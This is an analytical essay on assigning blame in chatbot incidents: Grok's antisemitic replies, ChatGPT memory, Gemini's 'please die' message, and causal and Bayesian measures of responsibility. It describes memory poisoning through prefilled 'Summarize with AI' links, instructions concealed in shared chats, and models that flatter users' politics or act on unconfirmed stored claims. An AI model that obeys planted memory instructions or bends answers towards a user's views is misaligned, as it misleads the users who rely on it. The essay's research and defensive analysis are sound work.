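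After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad replies around the clock.

### Rival explanations in July 2025

On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Czopek reports that xAI added lines to the published prompt over that weekend, including an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline that evening.

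Musk's first explanation, on July 9, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In the public threads on X, some users had clearly baited the bot. One asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, adds that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may omit the request that produced a reply. Readers of the threads could therefore tell that users had contributed to some of the replies, but not how many.

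Later that week xAI gave a more detailed account. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company's engineers had run *ablations* (removing one part of the context and measuring how the output changes) and identified three passages as the cause. These were instructions to "tell it like it is" without worrying about giving offence, to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A copy of the statement on the website *Groks instructies* describes the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Musk, too, now blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*.

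Ablation is the right kind of test for this question, but xAI's statement, as Engadget reproduces it, lists the lines xAI blamed without giving any results. Outsiders could not see how often Grok had produced hateful replies with and without each line. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, also noticed that the first line did not appear anywhere in the history of the files xAI had promised to publish.

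Meanwhile, people had proposed other causes. Some pointed to the published line about political incorrectness. Thezvi was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar, and thought xAI had probably also given the model further training. A commenter quoted in Thezvi's post noted that xAI had recently removed lines urging caution with posts on X and search results. The private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally throughout. This gives some support to xAI's account, because it suggests the cause was specific to the public bot, such as its instructions or the posts it was reading.

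xAI's account doesn't fit all the dates, though. Thezvi describes strongly partisan replies that seem to have begun soon after the July 4 upgrade, before the outdated instructions went live. A 16-hour error could explain the worst day but not those earlier replies. The lines that xAI deliberately added that weekend are an obvious possible cause of them.

Musk's first explanation and xAI's are compatible. If Grok was instructed to match the tone of the post it was answering, then an extremist post supplied the content and the instructions led the model to go along with it. Removing either might have prevented many of the replies. By xAI's account, its instructions had made the bot compliant, although Musk's phrase "too compliant" makes the users sound like the main cause. xAI had also put the bot on a public platform where people would predictably provoke it, so the users' part does little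 to reduce the company's share of the blame.

The description "independent of the underlying language model" is plausible if it means that the July 7 update left the model itself unchanged, but the choice of model may still have mattered. Another company's model might have followed the same three passages and been merely rude. Testing this would require giving several models the same posts and instructions.

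### What published prompts let outsiders check

When a company publishes a system prompt, outsiders can run their own experiments with it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer service, using the prompts that xAI had published at different times. Under the prompt from mid-May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the one from July 6, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The questions stayed the same while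 the prompt changed, so this is good evidence that the prompts affected the political slant of Grok's answers. The leftward shifts also suggest that xAI could not fully control the result.

The experiment depended on xAI having published the right text. Willison points out that in July the company was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and the line it blamed for the worst replies was missing from the published files. The files showed what xAI chose to upload, which was not always what the bot had received. Willison recommended that the files update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would fix this gap if outsiders could trust the automatic process.

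A complete and accurate system prompt can still mislead people about the cause of an answer, because it is only one part of the context. Within days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users found that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the system prompt did not instruct it to do this. The prompt called for sources representing all sides, so someone who had read only the prompt would have concluded that Grok did not favour Musk's views. xAI said that because the model could identify xAI as its maker, it looked for the company's position to align with it.

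Willison (2025) relays a second problem that xAI found at the same time. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". The outdated instructions were gone by then, but the publicity they had caused was now in the search results. xAI fixed both problems by adding lines to its prompts, including one instructing the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity. Anyone could read the changes on GitHub, which provided a good record of what the company had changed and roughly when. But that record did not include the search results Grok had received before a particular reply, which were the immediate cause of the surname answer.

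### From an old chat to a new context

Grok replied to thousands of people under the same instructions, so they could compare its answers. But a memory normally affects only one account, so nobody else gets the same odd answer, and the user may be the only person who could recognise its source.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tests memory products, divides their work into three steps: extracting short notes from a conversation, retrieving the relevant ones when the user starts another, and formatting them for the model. ChatGPT's oldest memory method is the *saved memory*, a note such as "User is vegetarian". ChatGPT can write one at the user's request or on its own. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory.

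In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, reports Johann Rehberger's finding that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of these chats, updated it frequently and inserted it into the context at the start of every new chat. Willison had previously assumed that ChatGPT searched old chats as needed.

Willison used a carefully worded request to get ChatGPT to print this summary. It contained several paragraphs on his technical interests and recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, and was fond of pelicans. It also listed his device, the average length of his messages and the share of recent messages that counted as "bad interaction quality". The model generated the printout, so it could contain errors, but much of it matched what Willison knew about himself, and it included statistics he had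 never typed.

He first noticed the feature when he uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background. ChatGPT's explanation was partly that he had mentioned the town before. In another case, he was testing whether a model could work out where he had taken a photograph, but had to start again when he realised it could already tell his location from earlier chats. A reader who saw only the photograph and the correct guess would have credited the model with a skill it might not have used.

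ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. According to OpenAI's current help page, an "improved memory" continually updates a broad summary, and some users can switch back to the older list of separate notes. ChatGPT now searches the history for relevant context only when that seems likely to improve a response. Rehberger's finding is therefore good evidence about a chat from mid-2025 but weaker evidence about one from December 2026.

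Some of ChatGPT's memory controls do less than their names suggest. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. A temporary chat creates no new memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. If a user says "I had memory off" or "it was a temporary chat", an investigator still needs to ask which settings applied.

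### Why two accounts get different answers

Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant in spring that she takes only vitamin D tablets, and the software saves "User takes only vitamin D tablets". In autumn her doctor prescribes a blood thinner, and she asks in a new chat, "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" The assistant says yes. When her partner asks the same question from an account with no memories, the assistant asks which tablets he means.

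The customer herself wrote the remark that decided the answer, and it was true at the time. By autumn she may have forgotten it, and nothing in the new chat reminds her of it, so it would be unfair to blame her for misleading the assistant. The deployer chose software that stored a temporary fact without a date and let the assistant rely on it for medical advice. The model may share the fault, since "only vitamin D" was a poor basis for a confident answer months later.

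A memory can also change an answer indirectly. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, to write a better web search query. Two people who type the same words could then get answers based on different pages, and the visible sources would not show that a memory had influenced the search.

On matters of opinion, the main worry is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a model bending its answer towards stored beliefs or traits of the user when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues tested models with context from real users. They had a model condense each user's personality into a memory of at most 20 sentences. According to the summary of the results in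 *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), models given such a profile often agreed with users more. Whether the models also adopted the user's point of view depended on whether they could infer it.

A remark about one subject may influence an answer about another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how assistants respond to users who have revealed their politics. Grok accommodated conservative users and gave centrist answers to liberals. It did this even on topics the user had expressed no view about, such as gun control. Someone who searches old chats for mentions of guns to explain a slanted answer on gun control might therefore miss the remark that influenced it.

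Different answers in two accounts don't prove that memory was responsible. A model's wording is partly random, so one account can get two different answers to the same question, and companies may run different versions of a model for different customers. A ChatGPT user can make a fairer comparison by asking the question several times in temporary chats, some with personalization and some without. If the strange answer appears only with personalization, a memory or a custom instruction is the likely cause. If it never reappears, the test is inconclusive, because the memory may have changed since the original answer.

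### Memories that outsiders plant

An outsider can plant a false note in an assistant's memory through indirect prompt injection or, more simply, through a link. Most major assistants accept web addresses that open a new chat with a message already filled in, and the operator of the website that supplies the link chooses the message.

Microsoft (2026) found companies planting instructions in visitors' AI assistants as advertising, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and an extra instruction, such as to remember the site as a trusted source. Reviewing 60 days of links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers counted 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance. Free tools let any website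 add such a button.

These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many of the instructions were saved in an assistant's memory, and says the technique's success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier. The study shows that ordinary companies were trying to influence assistants' memories, but not how many recommendations changed as a result.

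When an attempt works, the evidence is split between two conversations. The first contains the planted instruction, which appears as the user's own message. Weeks later, the user asks for advice in a new chat, where the instruction isn't visible, and gets a recommendation for the same company. In an example invented by Microsoft, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider on an assistant's advice, having forgotten clicking a summary button on a blog. A colleague who found the first chat might think the finance chief had asked for the bias. The link's address would show that the instruction came from the button, if anyone still had it. The company that wrote the instruction deserves most of the blame, and the assistant's provider deserves some for letting one click create a lasting preference. Users can check their saved memories for entries they don't recognise, but few would think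 to do so after reading a summary of a blog post.

### How stored claims gain authority

Memory software can also cause this kind of damage by itself, because it shortens what it stores. A customer who says "I think ibuprofen upset my stomach once, but I'm not sure" may end up with the note "User cannot tolerate ibuprofen". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) finds that cautious remarks turn into confident claims without any attacker, and that outdated claims remain in memory if the software never stores the correction. The agents in the study responded to the confident wording and disregarded where the claim had come from.

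In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a note loses its source. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of a pair, for example that the user lives in Seattle. In one history the user made the claim, while in the other it came from somewhere else, such as an outside report or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never confirmed it. They then had seven current models write memories from these histories, each following seven sets of instructions based mostly on real memory products.

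In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave an unconfirmed claim more authority than its source allowed, for instance by recording an outside report as a fact about the user. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it saved none of the unconfirmed claims. On average, the software left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their source intact and upgraded 17.8%, so about two-thirds of the unconfirmed claims it saved had gained authority. The upgrade rate ranged from 5.2% of all unconfirmed claims for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

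The researchers next gave the models prewritten notes and a task that depended on them, such as updating the user's profile. The models were supposed to act on the claim if it came from the user, and not otherwise.

| What the model received | Acted when it should not | Acted correctly when it should |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
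| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both source and label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the note contained only the claim, the models acted equally often in both cases, because nothing in the note distinguished the cases any longer. The general warning made the models act less often but no more selectively. Describing the source in words helped only a little. Zhan and colleagues got much better results with a *provenance label*, a mark that records who wrote a piece of context and how it got there. Their version stated what the claim could authorize.

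The rates in the table apply to notes that the researchers prepared. In a test of the whole process, where Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and then acted on them, it took unauthorized actions in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With labels that another model assigned automatically, it took none, and it completed 140 tasks correctly instead of 139. An investigator could also use such labels to see whether a harmful note originally came from the user or from someone else.

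The labels depend on the software correctly identifying who wrote each message. Zhan and colleagues' rules treated anything under the user role as authorized by the user, text from the assistant as less authoritative, and text from tools as unconfirmed. A "Summarize with AI" link puts a company's words into the user's own message, so under these rules the company's claim to be a trusted source would get the highest label. To prevent that, the software would also have to record whether the user typed the message or a link supplied it.

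## What can an outsider conclude about blame from an incomplete transcript?

Labels on stored notes help only people who can read the notes, and the public usually can't. In November 2024 anyone could open the conversation in which Google's Gemini told a student to die. Readers could see the messages but not the rest of the context, and they reached opposite conclusions about who was to blame.

### The "please die" conversation

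The student, Vidhay Reddy, was 29 and in graduate school in Michigan. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini AI tells the user to die* reports that the reply came after about 20 prompts on the welfare of elderly adults, and that a sibling posted screenshots and a link to the chat on Reddit. The reply called the reader "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that Reddy's sister Sumedha was next to him at the time and said the reply frightened them both. She can attest to what appeared on the screen, but she could not see the rest of the context either.

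The last message before the reply contained two true-or-false questions, one about children who live with their grandparents and one stating that people's social networks expand as they age. Between them were the label "Question 16 (1 point)" and, on its own line, the word "Listen". Some readers thought "Listen" was left over from a spoken instruction that Gemini had received but that was missing from the transcript.

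A quiz page explains the word "Listen" better than a hidden voice message does, although speech can go missing from a transcript. The points label and the answer options, run together as "TrueFalse", are typical of text copied from a web page along with its buttons. Many quiz pages have a "Listen" button that reads the question aloud, whereas a voice message would not normally leave that word in the middle of pasted text. But the quiz page doesn't explain why Gemini told the user to die.

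A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, blamed Reddy, concluding from the pasted text that he was cheating on an online test and that Gemini had responded appropriately. The transcript supports the claim that he pasted in questions, but it doesn't show that any rule forbade it. Even if he was cheating, that would be a matter between him and his university. Someone replied in the thread that a chatbot has still failed if it wishes death on a user who cheats.

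Other readers suspected a hidden input. Al-Sibai, in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, reports suggestions that the user had set up a "Gem", a custom persona for Gemini, to behave badly, or that he had inserted a message and then concealed it. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* adds that Gemini might have read an instruction in a Google Docs file, which the shared chat would not display. In that case, the user might not have known about the instruction.

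Giuseppe Liguori, the technology chief of the Italian search-marketing company SEOZoom, tested whether a user could conceal a message. According to the company's *Gemini AI*, he instructed Gemini to make false statements in an aggressive tone, then used a bug to remove those instructions before sharing the chat. Readers saw only the odd replies. The write-up is careless in places; for instance, it follows an instruction about Jim Carrey with a reply about an Italian television presenter. If the test worked as Liguori says, a shared link on Google's own site did not guarantee a complete conversation. But the test is not evidence that Reddy used the bug, and nobody has published any.

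Liguori also argued that such a specific and hostile message was unlikely to be a random error, but a model can fail in ways that aren't random. Two commenters in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *why is gemini telling the user to die*, suggested causes within the visible text. One thought the long series of repetitive questions resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI snaps, a pattern that training had failed to suppress. The other noted that several of the questions were about abuse, so Gemini might have been producing an example of verbal abuse. Nobody has confirmed either theory, but both show how something in the visible conversation could cause a model to fail.

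Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this was one of them, and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. In a statement on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google called the reply "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and said it was still investigating. Google did not give a cause in either statement. As Al-Sibai points out, Google did not blame the user, although it had an obvious interest in doing so and was the party most likely to have the full record.

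Public databases can make such a case look more settled than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* lists the cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". A machine chose these categories, and the entry draws on two news reports. The "cause" field records only which party is presented as the source of the risk.

Google bears some of the blame under every explanation, even if the user provoked the message, because its model wrote it and its filters let it through. The user's share depends entirely on the missing facts. If there was no hidden instruction, he did nothing to deserve the reply, but if he concealed one, he deceived the public and caused most of the alarm.

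### What the later reproductions tested

Within days, other people reported getting similar messages from Gemini. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes screenshots that Kol Tregaskes posted on X on November 15. A user had continued the shared chat by typing "But I don't want to". In one of its draft replies, Gemini wrote that it would be best for everyone if the user did die. PPC Land treats this as independent verification of the problem.

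Gemini's reply to the follow-up is poor evidence about what caused its original reply. The earlier messages, including the one telling the user to die, are still in the chat's context, and models tend to continue in the manner of their previous replies. The follow-up even asks Gemini to respond to its own demand. The second reply would be about equally likely whether a hidden instruction or a fault in the model caused the first, so it doesn't help anyone choose between those explanations.

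The continued chat weakens one argument for a hidden instruction. Liguori had wondered how the original message got past Google's filters, but the new drafts got past them too, apparently without a hidden instruction from the person typing. So the filters were weak enough for the first reply to get through without a special trick. Google also deserves some blame for the new messages themselves, since a safe assistant should have ended the exchange.

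A fairer test would give the same version of Gemini the conversation up to Reddy's last message, without the harmful reply, and have it answer many times. If the death wish recurred in a clean account, a hidden instruction would not be needed to explain it. If it did not recur, the result would be less conclusive. After 100 harmless replies, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million runs.

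The tester would also need exactly the same input. One user quoted by PPC Land said the bad replies came "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" (a blank space at the end of the message). The user didn't say how many times they had tried it, but the idea is plausible. In a later post on Google's forum, *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, a developer links a trailing space to a newer Gemini model's failure to label three objects in a photo in 80% of scans. A reader who retypes or copies a visible transcript can easily add or lose such a space.

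Nobody outside Google can run the fair test anymore. Google said it was disabling continuation of the chat, and it has replaced the model several times since. Disabling continuation was a sensible way to protect users, but it left the public unable to check the transcript.

### Putting numbers on the uncertainty

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a transcript or a record should change someone's mind. For two rival explanations, it reads:

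odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was a hidden instruction ÷ chance of the evidence if there was not)

Suppose a chatbot insults its user in a shared conversation. A sceptical reader initially thinks a hidden instruction from the user is three times as likely as a model failure, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of a hidden instruction. If a hoaxer who concealed an instruction would end up with the same visible messages as an honest user, the transcript is equally likely under both explanations, so reading it leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Rereading it may make the reader feel surer, but it adds no evidence.

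Suppose the provider now releases a record that shows no input beyond the visible messages. When there was no hidden instruction, records correctly show no extra input 95% of the time and wrongly include something, perhaps from another session, the other 5%. How much this record lowers the chance of a hidden instruction depends on how often records omit an instruction that was there. If they omit it 5% of the time, the new odds are 3 × 0.05 to 0.95, or about 0.16 to 1, and the chance of a hidden instruction falls to 14%. If they omit it half the time, the odds are 3 × 0.5 to 0.95, and the chance falls only to 61%.

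| Evidence | Chance of a hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 75% |
| Clean record that misses 5% of hidden instructions | 14% |
| Clean record that misses 50% | 61% |
| Instruction found, in a record that misses 5% | 98% |
| Instruction found, in a record that misses 50% | 97% |

The last two rows show that an incomplete record is still good evidence when it contains an instruction, but weak evidence when it doesn't. A provider that says "we found nothing" therefore needs to explain what its record would have captured, including whether it covers uploaded files, deleted messages and custom personas. For this reader, a clean record brings the probability of a hidden instruction below 50% only if the record misses fewer than about 32% of such instructions.

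A company's choice of words can serve as a rough substitute for a record. Elon Musk, for example, was quick to blame users for Grok's posts in July 2025. If a company would keep quiet about a user's hidden instruction 30% of the time, perhaps out of caution or concern for privacy, and would refrain from blaming an innocent user 95% of the time, then not blaming the user in the example would lower the chance of a hidden instruction from 75% to about 49%. These rates are guesses, and the result doesn't measure how likely it is that Reddy hid anything. Google's statement still counts in his favour, though it doesn't explain the output.

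The calculation also simplifies the choice, because a hidden instruction may not have come from the user. Someone else may have planted it in a document, for example. The user would then be blameless despite the hidden input, and the reader would need further evidence about who put it there.

### Viral cases and unseen retries

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds, here 3 to 1, and readers tend to set such odds by how strange the output looks. Many thought Gemini's reply was too bizarre to be spontaneous. This reasoning would work for a conversation picked at random, but people hear about conversations because they are bizarre.

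Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week and produces an unprovoked death wish in one of every 10 million. That makes ten a week, any of which might go viral. If hoaxers produce 30 equally convincing examples in the same week, the odds are 3 to 1 that a given example is a hoax, but if they produce only five, the odds are 2 to 1 that it is genuine. A reader would need to know how common both are, and can't work that out from how strange the output is. Providers can estimate these numbers better because they can search their own logs for similar replies.

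Transcripts that go viral mostly show no provocation, because people lose interest in a shocking reply when the user has plainly asked for it. An honest user's chat can spread this way, but so can one carefully edited to remove the provocation. Looking innocent is therefore weaker evidence that the user did not provoke the reply when a transcript is famous than when nobody selected it.

A user can also influence the output by trying repeatedly, without hiding anything in the context. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in 1,000, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The transcript of that answer looks the same whether it came on the first attempt or after thousands. Even a single question may involve several attempts. In 2024, Gemini produced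 multiple drafts of a reply, and a screenshot might show only the worst.

Retries became an issue in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper had filed examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI alleged that someone the Times had paid to "hack" its products had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. The Times replied in March that the hacking claim was false and that it had simply prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its articles.

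The two sides were partly answering different questions. If OpenAI's count is right, ordinary users would rarely see such text, which matters for estimating how much harm the outputs do. But the count doesn't show that the model had not memorised the articles, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce long passages by chance, however many times someone asks. The Times' description of its prompts shows what each attempt looked like but not how many failed.

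Even a complete record of one conversation would not show retries, because the failed attempts are in other conversations or discarded drafts. An investigator would have to ask the provider for the account's other requests from around the same time, or ask the user how many attempts they made. A person who publishes a shocking output can help by including that number.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

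Even a perfect record would establish only what the model received and, with some experiments, which parts affected its output. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a way to move from those facts to a judgment about people. It separates three things that everyday arguments confuse: whether something was a cause, how much responsibility it carries, and how much blame the person behind it deserves.

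They start from the idea that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes clearly caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also count something as a cause if it would have been decisive after some other changes, subject to conditions that exclude factors which played no part. The degree of responsibility depends on how many changes that takes:

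responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. These values don't have to add up to 1, so one person's full responsibility doesn't absolve anyone else.

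In another version of the pharmacy case, the customer now takes a blood thinner, but her old memory note lists only vitamin D. The assistant can also look up her prescription, and it has retrieved a web page that wrongly says ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the assistant says yes. How much of the error can be attributed to the note and the page depends on how the assistant used them.

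| How the assistant reached "yes" | Note | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Either the note or the page was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It needed both | 1 | 1 |
| It relied on the note and never used the page | 1/2 or 1 | 0 |

An investigator can't distinguish these three rows from a list of what was in the context. In the first row, removing the note alone changes nothing, because the assistant would look up the blood thinner, trust the page and still say yes. An investigator who removed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In the last row, the page was in the context and would have produced the same answer, but it played no part. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw is not a cause, and Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending on which hypothetical changes one considers.

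Blame also depends on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as expected responsibility, which is the average responsibility the action would have across the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

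Suppose the either-was-enough row is correct. The customer's remark has a responsibility of 1/2 because it led to the note, but her blame is close to zero because she could not have foreseen the result. The pharmacy chain decided to save notes without dates. Suppose it believed there was a 90% chance that the note would never mislead the assistant, an 8% chance that the note would produce a dangerous answer on its own, and a 2% chance that it would do so alongside a false web page. The chain's blame is then 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.09.

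The chain could keep its blame low by never testing its software, which seems wrong. Chockler and Halpern address this with the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is zero. But a lawyer can argue that the side effects were well documented and that the court should use what the doctor ought to have known. Similarly, if a reasonable trial would have shown the pharmacy chain that the three probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%, its blame rises to 0.45. Much of the argument in a real case would be about which set of probabilities to use.

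People who learn of a harm afterwards often judge it by a third set of probabilities, those assigned after the fact. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later treatment of the same measures, notes that a marksman who discovers which bullet was live has a degree of blame equal to his degree of responsibility. An outsider who has just read the note in a disclosed record is in a similar position. The danger now looks obvious to the outsider, who can easily forget that the customer could not see the note when she asked her question.

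These measures leave out things that matter morally. Chockler and Halpern deliberately ignore intentions and the alternatives a person had, so their measure can assign no more blame to a site owner who planted false advice than to one who made an honest mistake. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) describes a later account that includes the burden of acting differently. On that account, the pharmacy chain would deserve more blame for failing to date its notes, which is easy, than for failing to check every medical page on the web.

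### The case against each party

The case for blaming the user is that they control the prompt. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that writing a prompt is a moral act because it carries the user's assumptions and values into the answer. They expect users to avoid deceptive framing and to check the output. In their view, someone who steers a model towards a false claim and then presents the output as neutral analysis is deceiving people, even without meaning to. This argument is strong against a user who conceals an instruction or retries until something shocking appears, but much weaker for inputs that users don't know about, because they can't take care over text they have never seen. Germani and Spitale also accept that better prompts can't fix some problems, such as gaps in a model's training data.

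In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, Reddy argued for blaming the provider, comparing Gemini to an electrical device that starts a fire, for which the manufacturer is held responsible. The comparison works well when nobody knows the exact cause. The owner of a burnt-out toaster can't inspect its design, while the manufacturer can test it, improve it and insure against accidents. Similarly, a model's provider trains it, chooses its filters and is best placed to keep a record. Unlike a toaster, though, a model follows its user's written instructions. If the toaster's owner had rewired it to catch fire, most people would blame the owner, and a hidden instruction is a bit like rewiring. The comparison therefore supports presuming the provider responsible unless it can show that the user tampered with the product.

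The *deployer* is most like an employer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, point out that American law generally makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even when an employee acted independently. If the pharmacy chain would be liable for a pharmacist's bad advice, it seems odd for it to escape liability by replacing the pharmacist with software. The chain also chose the memory system, the search tool and the subject matter. Its best defense is that it rented the model and could not see the AI company's own system message or fix the model's reasoning. That is a good reason for the AI company to share the cost, but a poor reason for the customer to bear it.

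Many incidents justify blaming several parties at once. Germani and Spitale spread responsibility over users, developers, institutions and societies. A common worry is that if everyone is responsible, nobody will feel much pressure to change. Chockler and Halpern's measure partly addresses this worry, because two parties whose contributions were both necessary each get a responsibility of 1 rather than one half. An outsider with an incomplete transcript can often reasonably conclude, provisionally, that blame is shared, provided this conclusion follows from what each party could have done. Splitting blame evenly because the facts are missing would be unfair to a user who did nothing wrong.

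### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that people's judgments depend heavily on which contributors a story mentions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with British and American participants, all involving money lost when bank accounts were hacked. In the first, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to generate money and that the system had chosen on its own to hack the accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45.0, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations.

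The second study, with about 160 people, varied the instruction. When the user explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, the user's blame rose to 86.7 and the AI's fell to 47.4. People therefore treat the user's request as one of the main things to consider when assigning blame, and a hidden instruction is the kind of fact that would change their answer. Whether the AI chose only the method or the goal as well made almost no difference.

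The fourth study comes closest to the problem of missing contributors. Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, which had failed to do proper safety tests. The user's average blame was 36.4, about 0.4 standard deviations lower than the 49.7 in the version without the developer. The AI's score did not change significantly, and the developer received 82.2. In the new story, the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have increased the user's blame if it had any effect. In the fifth study, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acted on its plans, lowered the user's blame to 28.2.

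If mentioning another contributor reduces the blame placed on the user, a transcript that omits the contributor probably leaves too much blame on the user. This is an inference from these results, and the evidence for it is moderate. The drop from 49.7 to 36.4 comes from comparing participants in two separate studies, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

People also shift blame to others when they can no longer assign it to one party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam and a deletion of business data. Each juror judged two of four cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 jurors who passed a check on both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person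 and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

One juror originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer had taken over the AI's whole share, it would have had 55%. Scaling up everyone's share in proportion would have given it 47%. The juror instead gave the deployer 30%, raising the victim to 25% and the user to 45%. Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or the user, by the standard that the deployer should take all of it. By the proportional standard, the figure was 27%. Which standard is right is a moral question, but by either one, some of the blame first assigned to the AI moved to the victim or the user.

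The same jurors were fairly consistent about what made someone blameworthy. Before dividing the fault, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of second-round comparisons. Jurors who don't know that a deployer could read and edit a system prompt might therefore underestimate the deployer's ability to prevent the harm and assign it too little fault.

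Interview participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) also found fault with the user in every scenario, often because they thought the user should have understood the system's limits or stopped using it. Others blamed the programmer. The interviews show how people reason about blame, but not how common each view is.

People tend to give too little weight to the circumstances behind someone's behavior. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writers' real opinions on a scale from 10 to 70. When the students believed the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were about 60 for the supportive essays and 17 for the critical ones. When they knew someone else had assigned the side, the estimates were still about 44 and 23. If people make too little allowance for a constraint they know about,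 they are unlikely to make enough for one they have only been warned might exist.

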